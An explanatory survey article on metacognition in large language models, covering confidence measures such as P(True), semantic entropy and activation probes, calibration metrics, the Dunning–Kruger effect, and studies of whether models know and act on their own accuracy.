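# Metacognition, Overconfidence and the Dunning–Kruger Effect in Large Language Models

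## Confidence, calibration and the Dunning–Kruger effect explained

Metacognition is the capacity to judge one's own knowledge or performance and to act on that judgement. Exam candidates use it when they leave questions they are unsure about until last, and doctors use it when they ask a colleague for a second opinion. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce fluent text on almost any subject, and their wrong answers usually read as smoothly as their right ones. Researchers have therefore asked whether a model's internal workings or its text indicate how likely its answer is to be wrong. They have also asked how answers that sound too confident affect the people who rely on them.

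Studies disagree about how well models can distinguish the questions they will get right from the ones they will get wrong. Some researchers think models show a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which those who perform worst at a task overestimate their performance most. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) attribute part of the disagreement among studies to differences in how researchers measure a model's confidence.

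### How a model produces an answer

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software uses these probabilities to pick one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook chapter *Large Language Models*, treat it as the basic idea of the field that a system that can predict text can also write it. The model answers questions in the same way. In an example from another textbook chapter, *Transformers and Large Language Models*, a model is asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*. Once the answer begins with "Charles", the most probable next token is "Darwin".

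No step in this loop checks the answer against the world. The probabilities describe how a text is likely to continue, and researchers have to test whether these probabilities also carry information about truth. Developers usually train the model further so that it follows instructions and gives answers people like, and many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer. Both change the probabilities but leave the loop the same.

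### Four sources of a confidence figure

The simplest way to get a confidence figure from a model is to ask for one. Stated confidence is the probability a model gives, in words or numbers, that its answer is right, such as "I'm 70% sure". Anyone with a chatbot can collect it, because it needs no access to the model's workings. But the model generates this figure the same way it generates the rest of its text, and the figure shifts with the wording of the request, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes. Stated confidence is also coarse. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites an experiment with a 0–100 scale in which more than three quarters of the responses fell on just three values.

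Answer probability is the probability that the model's output distribution gives to an answer. On a multiple-choice question, the researcher reads off the probabilities of A, B, C and D. Open questions are harder because the probability of a single answer is split between different wordings, such as "Darwin" and "Charles Darwin". Researchers at the AI company Anthropic avoided this problem in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They had the model propose an answer, then asked it in a second query whether that answer was true. The paper calls the probability the model gives to "true" P(True).

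Consistency is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Because the model picks tokens partly at random, its answers can vary between runs, and the share that agree serves as the confidence score. The intuition is that "confident models should yield stable answers across repeated generations" (*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, 2025). Steyvers and Peters point to a theory of human confidence based on the same idea, in which people feel sure when the candidate answers that come to mind agree. However, a model can repeat the same mistake in every run. The method also requires extra computation, which *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) puts at roughly tenfold.

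A probe is a small predictor trained to estimate a quantity, here the chance that the model's answer is right, from the model's internal activations instead of its output. Activations are the numbers the model computes on the way from input to output, and a probe requires access to them. Researchers run the model on many questions with known answers, store the activations, label each answer right or wrong, fit the predictor to those labels and then test it on new questions. The model itself does not change. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes on all 36 layers of a model built to forecast news events. Because the labels come from outside the model, a successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

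These figures can diverge on the same questions. When Sarfati and colleagues increased the randomness with which their model picks tokens, the share of runs agreeing on the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, but stated confidence stayed close to 50% and accuracy stayed near 37%. A researcher who measured only consistency would have concluded that the model had become less sure.

### Monitoring and control

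Psychologists divide metacognition into monitoring, which is judging one's own accuracy, and control, which is acting on that judgement. For a model, control can mean abstention (declining to answer), checking a source, using more computation, or asking the user to clarify the question. Liu and colleagues build their survey on this division, though they find no settled definition of metacognition in LLM research. Many papers apply the word to any procedure in which a model rereads and revises its output.

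Behaviour can reveal monitoring without a verbal report. Steyvers and Peters describe experiments in which rats wait longer for a food reward after some decisions than after others, and the waiting times follow the same pattern as the confidence reports of humans and monkeys. Behaviour is weaker evidence of monitoring in models, because a model may have learned "I don't know" as a habit of phrasing that has little to do with what it can answer. Good monitoring also does not guarantee good control. Liu and colleagues report that models often fail to adjust their behaviour even when their internal states contain usable information about likely failure. An engineer can add control externally, with a program that sends every answer below some confidence threshold to a person.

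### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate it with 100 predictions, each at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration means that this holds at every level of confidence $p$:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

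No finite test can check every value of $p$, so researchers sort the answers into bins, for instance one for every ten percentage points, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(m) - \text{conf}(m)\bigr|$$

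Here $n$ is the number of answers, $M$ is the number of bins, $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy over the whole set of questions.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 answers at 95% confidence and gets 40 of them right, and it gives the other 50 at 60% and gets 30 right. Accuracy is 70% and mean confidence 77.5%, so the model is overconfident by 7.5 percentage points. In the 95% bin accuracy is 80%, a gap of 0.15. In the 60% bin there is no gap. Each bin holds half the answers, so

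$$\text{ECE} = 0.5 \times 0.15 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.075$$

A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. Yet its confidence scores cannot help anyone find the wrong answers, because they have the same score as the right ones.

That model lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Psychologists often call it metacognitive sensitivity. The usual measure is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Sarfati and colleagues explain it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. The AUROC is the share of such bets won, with a tie counting as half a win. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model that always gives 70% scores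 0.5. The model with two levels of confidence scores about 0.62, which is poor but better than chance.

Calibration is easier to repair than discrimination. If tests show that answers given with 95% confidence are right only 80% of the time, an engineer can relabel them as 80%, and in the example the ECE drops to zero. The AUROC stays at 0.62 because relabelling doesn't change the order of the answers. For the same reason, relabelling can't separate right answers from wrong ones for the model that always gives 70%. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, a similar correction with one adjustable number, worked surprisingly well on most of the image and text classifiers they tested.

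Discrimination and calibration also differ in real models. Sarfati and colleagues compared their forecasting model's stated confidence with the output of a probe over 3,020 forecasts. The two discriminated almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.758 for stated confidence and 0.756 for the probe, but the probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093. Forecasts that the model put at 93% came true 70% of the time. Because discrimination and calibration are separate measures, two findings that look contradictory can both be true. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* reports that, in models tuned on human feedback, stated confidence can be better calibrated than raw answer probabilities. Steyvers and Peters report that answer probabilities usually discriminate better than stated confidence.

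ECE uses absolute gaps, so it does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, as *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) points out. Overconfidence, measured as mean confidence minus accuracy, does show the direction, but errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, a model might give 70% confidence on 50 hard questions and get 60% of them right, then give 80% on 50 easy ones and get 90% right. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so overconfidence is zero, while the ECE is 0.10. Psychologists call this pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones the hard–easy effect. Errors can also cancel within a bin, which is why *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) finds that binning can severely understate the true error. A low ECE calculated from a few wide bins may therefore be misleading.

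Some researchers correct discrimination for ability at the task, using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how observers tell a signal from noise. They compare how well the answers pick out the right option (d′) with how well confidence picks out the right answers (meta-d′). The ratio meta-d′/d′ is 1 when confidence captures all the information behind the answers, and lower when some of it is lost. Liu and colleagues cite a comparison of models in which the AUROC and this ratio produced exactly opposite rankings, so the choice of measure can decide the result.

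### The Dunning–Kruger effect

The Dunning–Kruger effect is named after two psychologists then at Cornell University. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) gave undergraduates tests of humour, logic and grammar and asked them to rate themselves against their fellow students. For humour, 65 students rated 30 jokes, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of professional comedians. The other tests had definite right answers. Across the four studies, students in the bottom quarter placed themselves at the 62nd percentile on average but scored at the 12th, meaning that about 88% of their peers did better.

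Three of the studies asked students to rank their test score as well as their general ability:

| Test | Bottom quarter: actual percentile | Bottom quarter: own estimate | Top quarter: actual percentile | Top quarter: own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning (45 students) | 12 | 62 | 86 | 68 |
| Grammar (84 students) | 10 | 61 | 89 | 70 |
| Logic puzzles (140 students) | 13 | 53 | 90 | 79 |

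Kruger and Dunning attribute the pattern to poor performers' lack of metacognitive skill. In many fields, they argue, people need the same knowledge to do a task well as to judge whether they have done it well. Someone who doesn't know a grammar rule, for example, will break it and not notice.

Two further experiments tested this. Some weeks after the grammar test, students from the top and bottom quarters graded the papers of five peers. The bottom quarter's marks correlated less closely with the true scores, averaging 0.37 against 0.66 for the top quarter. The weak students did not lower their opinion of their own work after seeing better papers, while the strong students raised theirs. Kruger and Dunning conclude that the strong students had judged their own work about right and had overrated everyone else's.

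In the logic puzzle study, half the students received a short training packet after the test, and then all of them marked which of their original answers they thought were right. Students in the bottom quarter had solved 0.3 of the 10 puzzles on average. Those who received training correctly judged whether an answer was right for 9.3 of their 10 answers, and they lowered their estimate of their own score from 5.3 to 1.0. Those without training judged only 3.5 correctly, and their estimate rose slightly. This is the paper's best evidence for its explanation, and it was meant partly to answer the objection that statistics alone would produce the pattern, which critics have since pressed much harder. However, the marking task is flawed because it mixes overconfidence with poor ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A student who got nearly every answer wrong and optimistically marked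 them all as right would score close to zero.

Weak students overestimated themselves by a wide margin but still rated themselves lower than strong students did, contrary to the popular claim that the least competent people are the most confident. In every row of the table, the bottom quarter rated itself below the top quarter (62 against 68, 61 against 70, and 53 against 79). The nearest thing to an exception is the estimated number of right answers on the logical reasoning test, where the bottom quarter guessed 14.2 out of 20 and the top quarter 14.0. The true figures were 9.6 and 16.9. Kruger and Dunning use "incompetent" for people who do worse than their peers at one particular task, not for people who are stupid in general. They expect no overestimation where people have no idea how to begin, as with translating Slovenian proverbs.

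Applying the effect to LLMs takes some care because the students ranked themselves against other people, whereas tests of models normally collect a confidence figure for each answer, which is closer to the students' guesses at their raw scores. The pattern and its explanation also require different evidence. To show the pattern, a researcher only needs to find that overconfidence grows as accuracy falls. To support the explanation, the researcher needs to show that poor performers are worse at discrimination, which means telling their right answers from their wrong ones. A weak model could be badly overconfident and still usually give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

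### Over-reliance and automation bias

A confidence figure matters because people act on the answer. Over-reliance means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it or using one's own judgement. The two often occur together, but a reader who checks an answer carefully and still misses the error has over-relied without automation bias. Accepting every answer without checking is automation bias even if all the answers are correct. Steyvers and Peters warn that people depend heavily on verbal signs of doubt, so they may rely on a model that omits them more than its accuracy justifies.

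The stakes are higher when the reader is an official, meaning someone who exercises public authority, such as a civil servant, a judge or a police officer. Suppose a benefits officer puts 100 questions about claims to the two-level model from the worked example and checks by hand only the answers below 80% confidence. The officer checks 50 answers and, if the checks are sound, catches the 20 errors among them. The other 50 go through unchecked at 95% confidence, which implies two or three errors, but ten of them are wrong. The officer has over-relied on the model ten times, but this is hardly automation bias, because the rule was sensible and the model's stated confidence was too high. Under the same rule, the officer would have to check all 100 answers from the perfectly calibrated model that always gives 70%.

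## The view that models have usable knowledge of their own accuracy

Many researchers think that a language model computes information about whether its answer is likely to be right, and that people can extract and use this information. This could be true even if the model stated its confidence inaccurately or wrote every answer in the same assured tone, as long as some other measurement separated its right answers from its wrong ones. It is harder to establish whether the information is specific to the model or only reflects how difficult the question is, and whether the model's behaviour depends on it.

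### Asking a model whether its own answer is true

The best-known early evidence comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), in which Kadavath and colleagues tested four models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. Most of their experiments used models trained only to predict text, without the later tuning that makes a chatbot. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest model's answer probabilities were well calibrated, and calibration improved with size in almost every test.

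For open questions, the researchers used a measure called P(True). In a second query, they showed the model the question and its own answer with two options, (A) true and (B) false, and P(True) was the probability the model gave to "(A)". The prompt did not identify the answer as the model's own, so P(True) measures how the model rates a piece of text rather than whether it remembers having been unsure.

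The researchers tested this on trivia, arithmetic, missing words, school maths problems and short computer programs. Answers to which the 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. The gap grew with model size, and the researchers conclude that larger models improved faster at checking answers than at producing them.

Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was close to 50% for most answers and poorly calibrated. Adding 20 examples of judged answers improved calibration more than discrimination. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, though less for programs and long maths solutions. Replacing the last option of a multiple-choice question with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

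P(True) remains unreliable as a probability in later models. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, measured it on ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and found an average ECE between 0.27 and 0.37 on their three sets of questions. Changing only the language of the instruction asking for the judgement moved the ECE by up to 0.04, even though the answers stayed the same. Unlike the main models in the 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues, these ten had been tuned to follow instructions. Kadavath and colleagues had also found poor calibration in a tuned model and largely corrected it with a single temperature adjustment. P(True) therefore needs to be recalibrated before it can be read as a percentage.

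### Predicting success before answering

The same researchers also trained models to predict, from a question alone, their probability of answering it correctly. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know". For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the fraction that were right as the target, so 20 right answers gave a target of two thirds. They then added a small extra output to the model and trained the whole model further so that this output, read at the end of the question, was close to the target.

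On new trivia questions P(IK) was well calibrated and discriminated well. The researchers then applied it to other kinds of task, and compared it with a version trained on trivia, arithmetic, missing words and programs together. Neither version had trained on the maths word problems. The AUROCs for the largest model were:

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
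| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing words | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python programs | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Some discrimination carried over from trivia to every other task, more so in larger models, but calibration mostly did not. The trivia-trained version was usually underconfident on new tasks, and on missing words it gave low scores to almost everything. Broader training improved calibration on the maths word problems but turned underconfidence there into overconfidence. Someone who tested such a predictor on one kind of question would therefore learn little about how to interpret its percentages on another.

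P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt, though the researchers had trained it only on bare questions. The model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. Hints for maths problems also raised P(IK), while hints taken from unrelated problems lowered it. Hints that led to a wrong answer produced lower scores than good hints, but the scores were still somewhat too high.

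### Measuring the spread of repeated answers

Both methods rely on a judgement, either from the model itself or from an output trained to make one. Consistency checks instead compare the model's answers to the same question and treat disagreement as a warning. Counting identical answers works for multiple choice but fails for free text, where "Idaho" and "It was the state of Idaho" are the same answer in different words. Semantic entropy, a method that Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, therefore counts answers by meaning rather than wording.

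The software asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. A second model then compares the answers in pairs and groups two answers together if each implies the other. Finally the software measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. In the simplest version, if $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

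Suppose that, of ten answers to the rodeo question, five mean Idaho, three mean Texas and two mean Wyoming. Then

$$H = -(0.5 \ln 0.5 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 1.03$$

If all ten answers mean Idaho, the entropy is 0, even if each is worded differently. Counting wordings instead of meanings could give the same answers a score of 2.30, the maximum for ten answers, and raise a false alarm. Because entropy is not a probability of error, someone has to test the method on questions with known answers and choose the level above which an answer needs checking.

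Semantic entropy detects variation in the meaning of a model's answers, which often accompanies guessing, so it cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time. If the model has wrongly learned from its training text that the hall of fame is in Texas, all ten answers will mean Texas and the entropy will be 0, as it would be for a well-known fact. Liu and colleagues cite work that found such high-certainty false answers consistently across models and tasks. Entropy can also be high when every answer is right, as when a model asked to name a civil rights leader gives ten different correct names.

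### Reading the chance of success from activations

A probe might still catch a repeated error if the model's activations differ between facts it has learned correctly and facts it has not. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested probes on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes used activations from after the last word of the question, before the model began to answer. Unlike the P(IK) experiments, these did not alter the model.

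Their probe is about as simple as a probe can be. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly ($\mu_{\text{true}}$) and for questions it got wrong ($\mu_{\text{false}}$), and took the difference between the averages as a direction, $w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$. The score of a new question with activations $h$ is its position along that direction, measured from the midpoint $\mu$ of the two averages:

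$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu)^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

They fitted the direction on trivia questions and then tested it on other subjects. For comparison they asked each model to state its chance of success as a percentage, and they trained a separate predictor that saw only the text of the question and nothing from inside the model. For the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROCs were:

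| Questions | Probe | Stated confidence | Predictor using question text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.826 | 0.580 | 0.759 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.708 | 0.594 | 0.583 |
| Countries of cities | 0.880 | 0.694 | 0.672 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.770 | 0.665 | 0.568 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.835 | 0.913 | 0.449 |
| Maths word problems | 0.499 | 0.598 | 0.573 |

On questions about birth years, cities and medals, the probe outperformed both alternatives in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. Just 160 trivia questions were enough for a robust result. Some models occasionally wrote "I don't know" even though the prompt pressed for an answer, and the questions where they did so clustered at the low end of the scale. This suggests that the direction is related to whether a model attempts an answer.

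The comparison with stated confidence somewhat overstates the probe's advantage. Several of the smaller models barely varied their percentages in any useful way, and for Llama 3.1 8B stated confidence scored about 0.50, no better than chance, on all four factual subjects. In the forecasting model that Sarfati and colleagues studied, stated confidence discriminated as well as a probe did. The text-only predictor, which was also trained on trivia, beat the probe on trivia for five of the six models, and the probe's advantage appeared when the subject changed.

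The probe did not generalise to maths word problems, where its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.60 for every model. *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) found a similar limit. Reading the activations at the exact tokens that contain the answer improved error detection, but the probes generalised only between tasks that need similar skills. There may be no single signal for being right, in which case a probe that works for factual recall has to be fitted and tested again for legal reasoning or arithmetic.

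Probes also miss some of the same errors as semantic entropy. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, distinguish false answers that a model produces by recalling something it associates with the subject from false answers with no such basis. Standard methods reliably detect the second kind, which leaves a distinctive pattern in the activations. They fail on the first kind, because its activations largely overlap with those for true answers. On this account, probes mostly detect whether the model has recalled anything, which is a good guide to accuracy only when most of what it recalls is true.

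### Knowledge of itself or of the question

A probe can predict a model's errors without detecting anything specific to that model. Obscure questions are hard for every model, so a system that only recognised obscurity would appear to know its own accuracy. The distinction doesn't matter to an engineer who only wants a warning, but it matters for the claim that a model knows its own accuracy.

To address this problem, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different text. They used only trivia questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. Model A's average P(IK) was 46.3% on the 650 questions that only A got right and 40.8% on the 826 that only B got right. Model B's was 47.7% on its own successes and 40.9% on A's. Each model's predictions therefore contained some information about that model in particular, but the differences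 were only about 6 percentage points. In a second test, they also trained each model to predict the other's successes. B predicted its own success better than A did, but both models predicted A's success equally well.

Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, applied the same idea to probes. For three models of similar size, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, they tried to predict which questions each model would answer correctly, using either its own activations or those of the other two. Over all questions, a model's own activations offered no consistent advantage. This weakens one inference from *No Answer Needed*, whose probes beat a predictor that saw only the question text. Part of that lead may come from a richer representation of the question that any capable model would provide.

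But any two of the three models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe on Gemma could predict Llama's successes by predicting Gemma's. When Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, each model's own activations predicted its success better than the other model's did, by about 5%, in all nine factual comparisons. The advantage grew from the early-to-middle layers onward, as one would expect if it reflected retrieval from the model's own memory. In mathematics they found no advantage at any layer.

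Models appear to have some private information about their own factual knowledge, but it is a small part of what probes use. Probes also had much lower AUROCs on the disputed questions than on the full sets, whether they used a model's own activations or another model's. Most of the usable warning that an answer may be wrong comes from recognising hard questions, and a second model could supply much of that warning.

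### Acting on uncertainty

None of this shows that a model's behaviour depends on the information. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), Christopher Ackerman tested that with two games that don't ask the model for a confidence figure, an approach borrowed from research on animals that can opt out of a difficult test. Ackerman ran the games on models released between early 2024 and August 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

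In the Delegate Game, the model sees a record of a teammate's earlier results. It then answers each new question or delegates it to the teammate, aiming for the highest combined number of correct answers. Ackerman had already tested every model on the same questions without a teammate. A model that uses its own uncertainty should answer the questions it got right in that test and delegate the ones it got wrong. It could also succeed by relying on superficial cues, for example by delegating every long question, so Ackerman controlled statistically for topic, length and similar features.

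The remaining correlation between earlier success and the decision to answer was at most 0.3, out of a possible 1. Newer models generally did better than older ones, but few showed an effect on all four sets of questions. When Ackerman replaced earlier success with the spread of the model's earlier answer probabilities, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 in the best case. This is a fairer test of whether models use the signal they have, since a model's decisions could closely track its uncertainty and still correlate weakly with earlier success if that uncertainty predicted success poorly.

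Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted whether a model would delegate did so in the wrong direction. For instance, several models delegated questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. OpenAI's models were nearly always too reluctant to delegate. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its team more accurate than the better of the two players alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

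The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman repeated a question from the earlier test, told the model that its previous answer was wrong and asked for a different one, without showing that answer. To avoid repeating it, the model has to work out what it would have said. Ackerman compared how often models changed their answers after this prompt and after a neutral message that the first response had been lost. Many models changed their answers more often when told the first was wrong, but the increase was at best half of what perfect self-prediction would give. For three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini), none of the alternative strategies Ackerman tested, such as picking at random, explained the increase on either of two question sets.

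These are correlations. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) went further by changing a model's confidence and measuring the effect on abstention. They first gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option factual questions and recorded its answer probabilities. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain, which the prompt recommended whenever no answer was clearly correct. GPT-4o abstained 56.6% of the time. Its earlier answer probabilities predicted when it would abstain, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or any other factor tested. Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek and Qwen showed similar patterns.

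The researchers ran the causal test on Gemma, whose activations they could alter. They subtracted Gemma's average activations on 25 low-confidence questions from its average on 25 high-confidence ones, then added or subtracted this difference while Gemma answered new questions. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed hardest towards low confidence and 7.0% when pushed hardest towards high confidence. This is good evidence that something in the activations controls abstention, but slightly weaker evidence that it is confidence in the answer. The researchers had sorted the questions by comparing the probability of the best answer with that of the abstention option, so the difference may partly represent a tendency to abstain.

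Abstention also reduced GPT-4o's wrong answers by 229, but it reduced its right answers by 337. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. On a separate set of similar questions, its answer probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90, so a simple cut-off on them should have removed most of the errors while keeping as many answers. The prompt may partly explain the result, since it warned that some questions had no correct option when they all did. Even so, an external program could probably have used the model's confidence much better than the model did. This fits the claim that the information exists and can be extracted, and it shows why the claim doesn't extend to the model using that information well.

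Gemma's activations just before the answer predicted its stated confidence and answer probabilities fairly well, but they predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.59. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that internal confidence drives the decision to abstain, rather than privileged access to whether the answer is right. A model whose confidence determines when it abstains can therefore still abstain on the wrong questions.

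Small changes in the text can also override whatever information a model has about its own accuracy. In 18 experiments with open models, *Nudgeability* (2026) changed one inserted sentence from an expression of confidence to an expression of doubt. Delegation rose by a median of 20.6 percentage points, and by more than 60 points in some larger models. The models' choices carried some information about their competence, but whether they switched on a question was only weakly related to whether they could answer it alone.

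### Noticing changes to internal states

Researchers at Anthropic have tested whether a model can report on its activations at all. Conversation alone cannot settle this, because a model trained on thousands of human descriptions of doubt can write a convincing one regardless of what is happening inside it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore recorded the pattern of activations that goes with a known concept, added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The concept never appears in the text, so the model cannot learn about it by rereading the conversation.

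*Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the planted concept about 20% of the time, and did best when Lindsey added it about two thirds of the way through the network. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across varied prompts, mostly in models further trained as assistants. *Latent Introspection* also reports signs of detection in the token probabilities of open models, and these signs are weaker in the final layers than in earlier ones. Some of the information therefore seems to fade before the output, as one would expect if models hold more information than they express.

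These results bear only indirectly on accuracy. A model that detects a foreign concept in its activations might still fail to detect that it has a date wrong. The experiments could establish a precondition for honest reports of doubt, namely that a model's statements about itself can depend on its internal state, but even this is disputed. In a 2026 critique discussed in both *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* and *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald argue that models often detect that something is odd but then guess what it is, tending towards common words. *Can LLMs Introspect?* raises the more basic doubt that a model may simply be reacting to an irregularity, as it would to strange input, and reporting the reaction without representing its own state.

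Training can greatly improve detection. Rivera and Africa, cited in the same paper, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to notice such interference, and it reached 95.5% detection with no false alarms. But training may build a special-purpose detector rather than reveal an ability the model already had. The same doubt applies to P(IK), which the whole model was trained to produce, but not to P(True) or to probes on unaltered models.

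## The view that a model's stated confidence is not self-knowledge

A model's activations may contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence does not reflect. Sceptics argue that models learn from human text how sure people usually sound about different topics, and that stated confidence mostly reproduces this pattern. Stated confidence can still be useful if it reflects how hard a question is, which also seems to be most of what probes detect in activations.

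Much of the sceptics' evidence comes from experiments that change something that has little or no effect on accuracy, such as the role a model plays, and check whether the model's stated confidence changes.

### Answering as an expert or a layperson

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B on multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, from high-school to expert level. They told each model to play an expert in the subject, a layperson or a randomly chosen person, and to answer ten questions at a time. In a separate prompt, they asked the model in the same role how many of the ten it could answer correctly. Accuracy was about the same in every role, but all three models gave higher estimates when playing experts and lower ones when playing laypeople.

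The researchers also assigned the models roles by gender, race and age, and again their accuracy hardly changed. Llama and Claude underestimated their scores in all these roles, more so when playing women than men, and when playing people under 25 or over 54 than people aged 25 to 54. GPT-4o's estimates varied much less. The paper's account of the results for race is inconsistent.

A defender of stated confidence can reply that a low estimate is a sensible prediction of how a layperson would do, and that the answers failed to fit the role. The experiment also measured average confidence over sets of questions, which can't show whether discrimination changed. A role that lowers every estimate by the same amount worsens calibration but leaves discrimination unchanged. The finding still matters in practice, because a developer who writes "you are an expert" into a model's instructions may raise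 its stated confidence without making the model more accurate.

Xu and colleagues also found that asking for the estimate separately from the answers reduces overconfidence. They compared three procedures. In the first, the model gave a confidence figure with each answer. In the second, it answered ten questions and then estimated how many it had got right. In the third, it estimated how many it would get right and answered the questions in a separate prompt. The table gives the average ECE over nine sets of questions, calculated from the results for each set because the paper swaps the GPT-4o and Claude averages.

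| Model | Confidence with each answer | Estimate after answering | Estimate without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

The last two columns are the fairest to compare because both use one estimate for every ten questions. The improvement came mostly from hard questions. On college biology, where Llama got 90% right, estimating separately made it underconfident and raised its ECE from 0.01 to 0.17. The largest change came on 100 questions from SimpleQA, a difficult test of short factual answers. GPT-4o's average confidence was 87% when it gave a figure with each answer, against 31% accuracy, and 25% when it estimated separately, against 36% accuracy.

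Xu and colleagues conclude that answering and estimating confidence are distinct processes. A defender would say the result shows that a model can produce a realistic estimate if asked in the right way. A sceptic can point out that a model estimating without answering has only the questions to go on, so its better estimates may come from judging well how hard the questions are.

### Judging its own answers

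Confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models multiple-choice questions, each with a proposed answer. They placed the same answer either in the model's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. They measured confidence as P(True), as a percentage, and as a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". Average confidence was 16, 18 and 27 percentage points higher, respectively, when the answer was in the model's turn.

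The researchers repeated this for all four options of every question. Only one option can be right, so the four confidence figures should add up to 100%. Their average total was between 198% and 315% in the model's turn, depending on the method, and between 135% and 243% in the user's message.

This suggests a simple remedy, which is to copy the model's answer into a user message and ask the model to judge it there. Compared with the usual arrangement, this lowered average ECE by 0.10 for P(True), 0.18 for percentages and 0.26 for phrases. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 26%" refers to the last figure, which is an absolute drop in ECE rather than a relative one. The bias was usually smaller on maths problems and on factual questions without listed options. It also appeared in GPT-5.2, where the difference in ECE was between 0.08 and 0.11.

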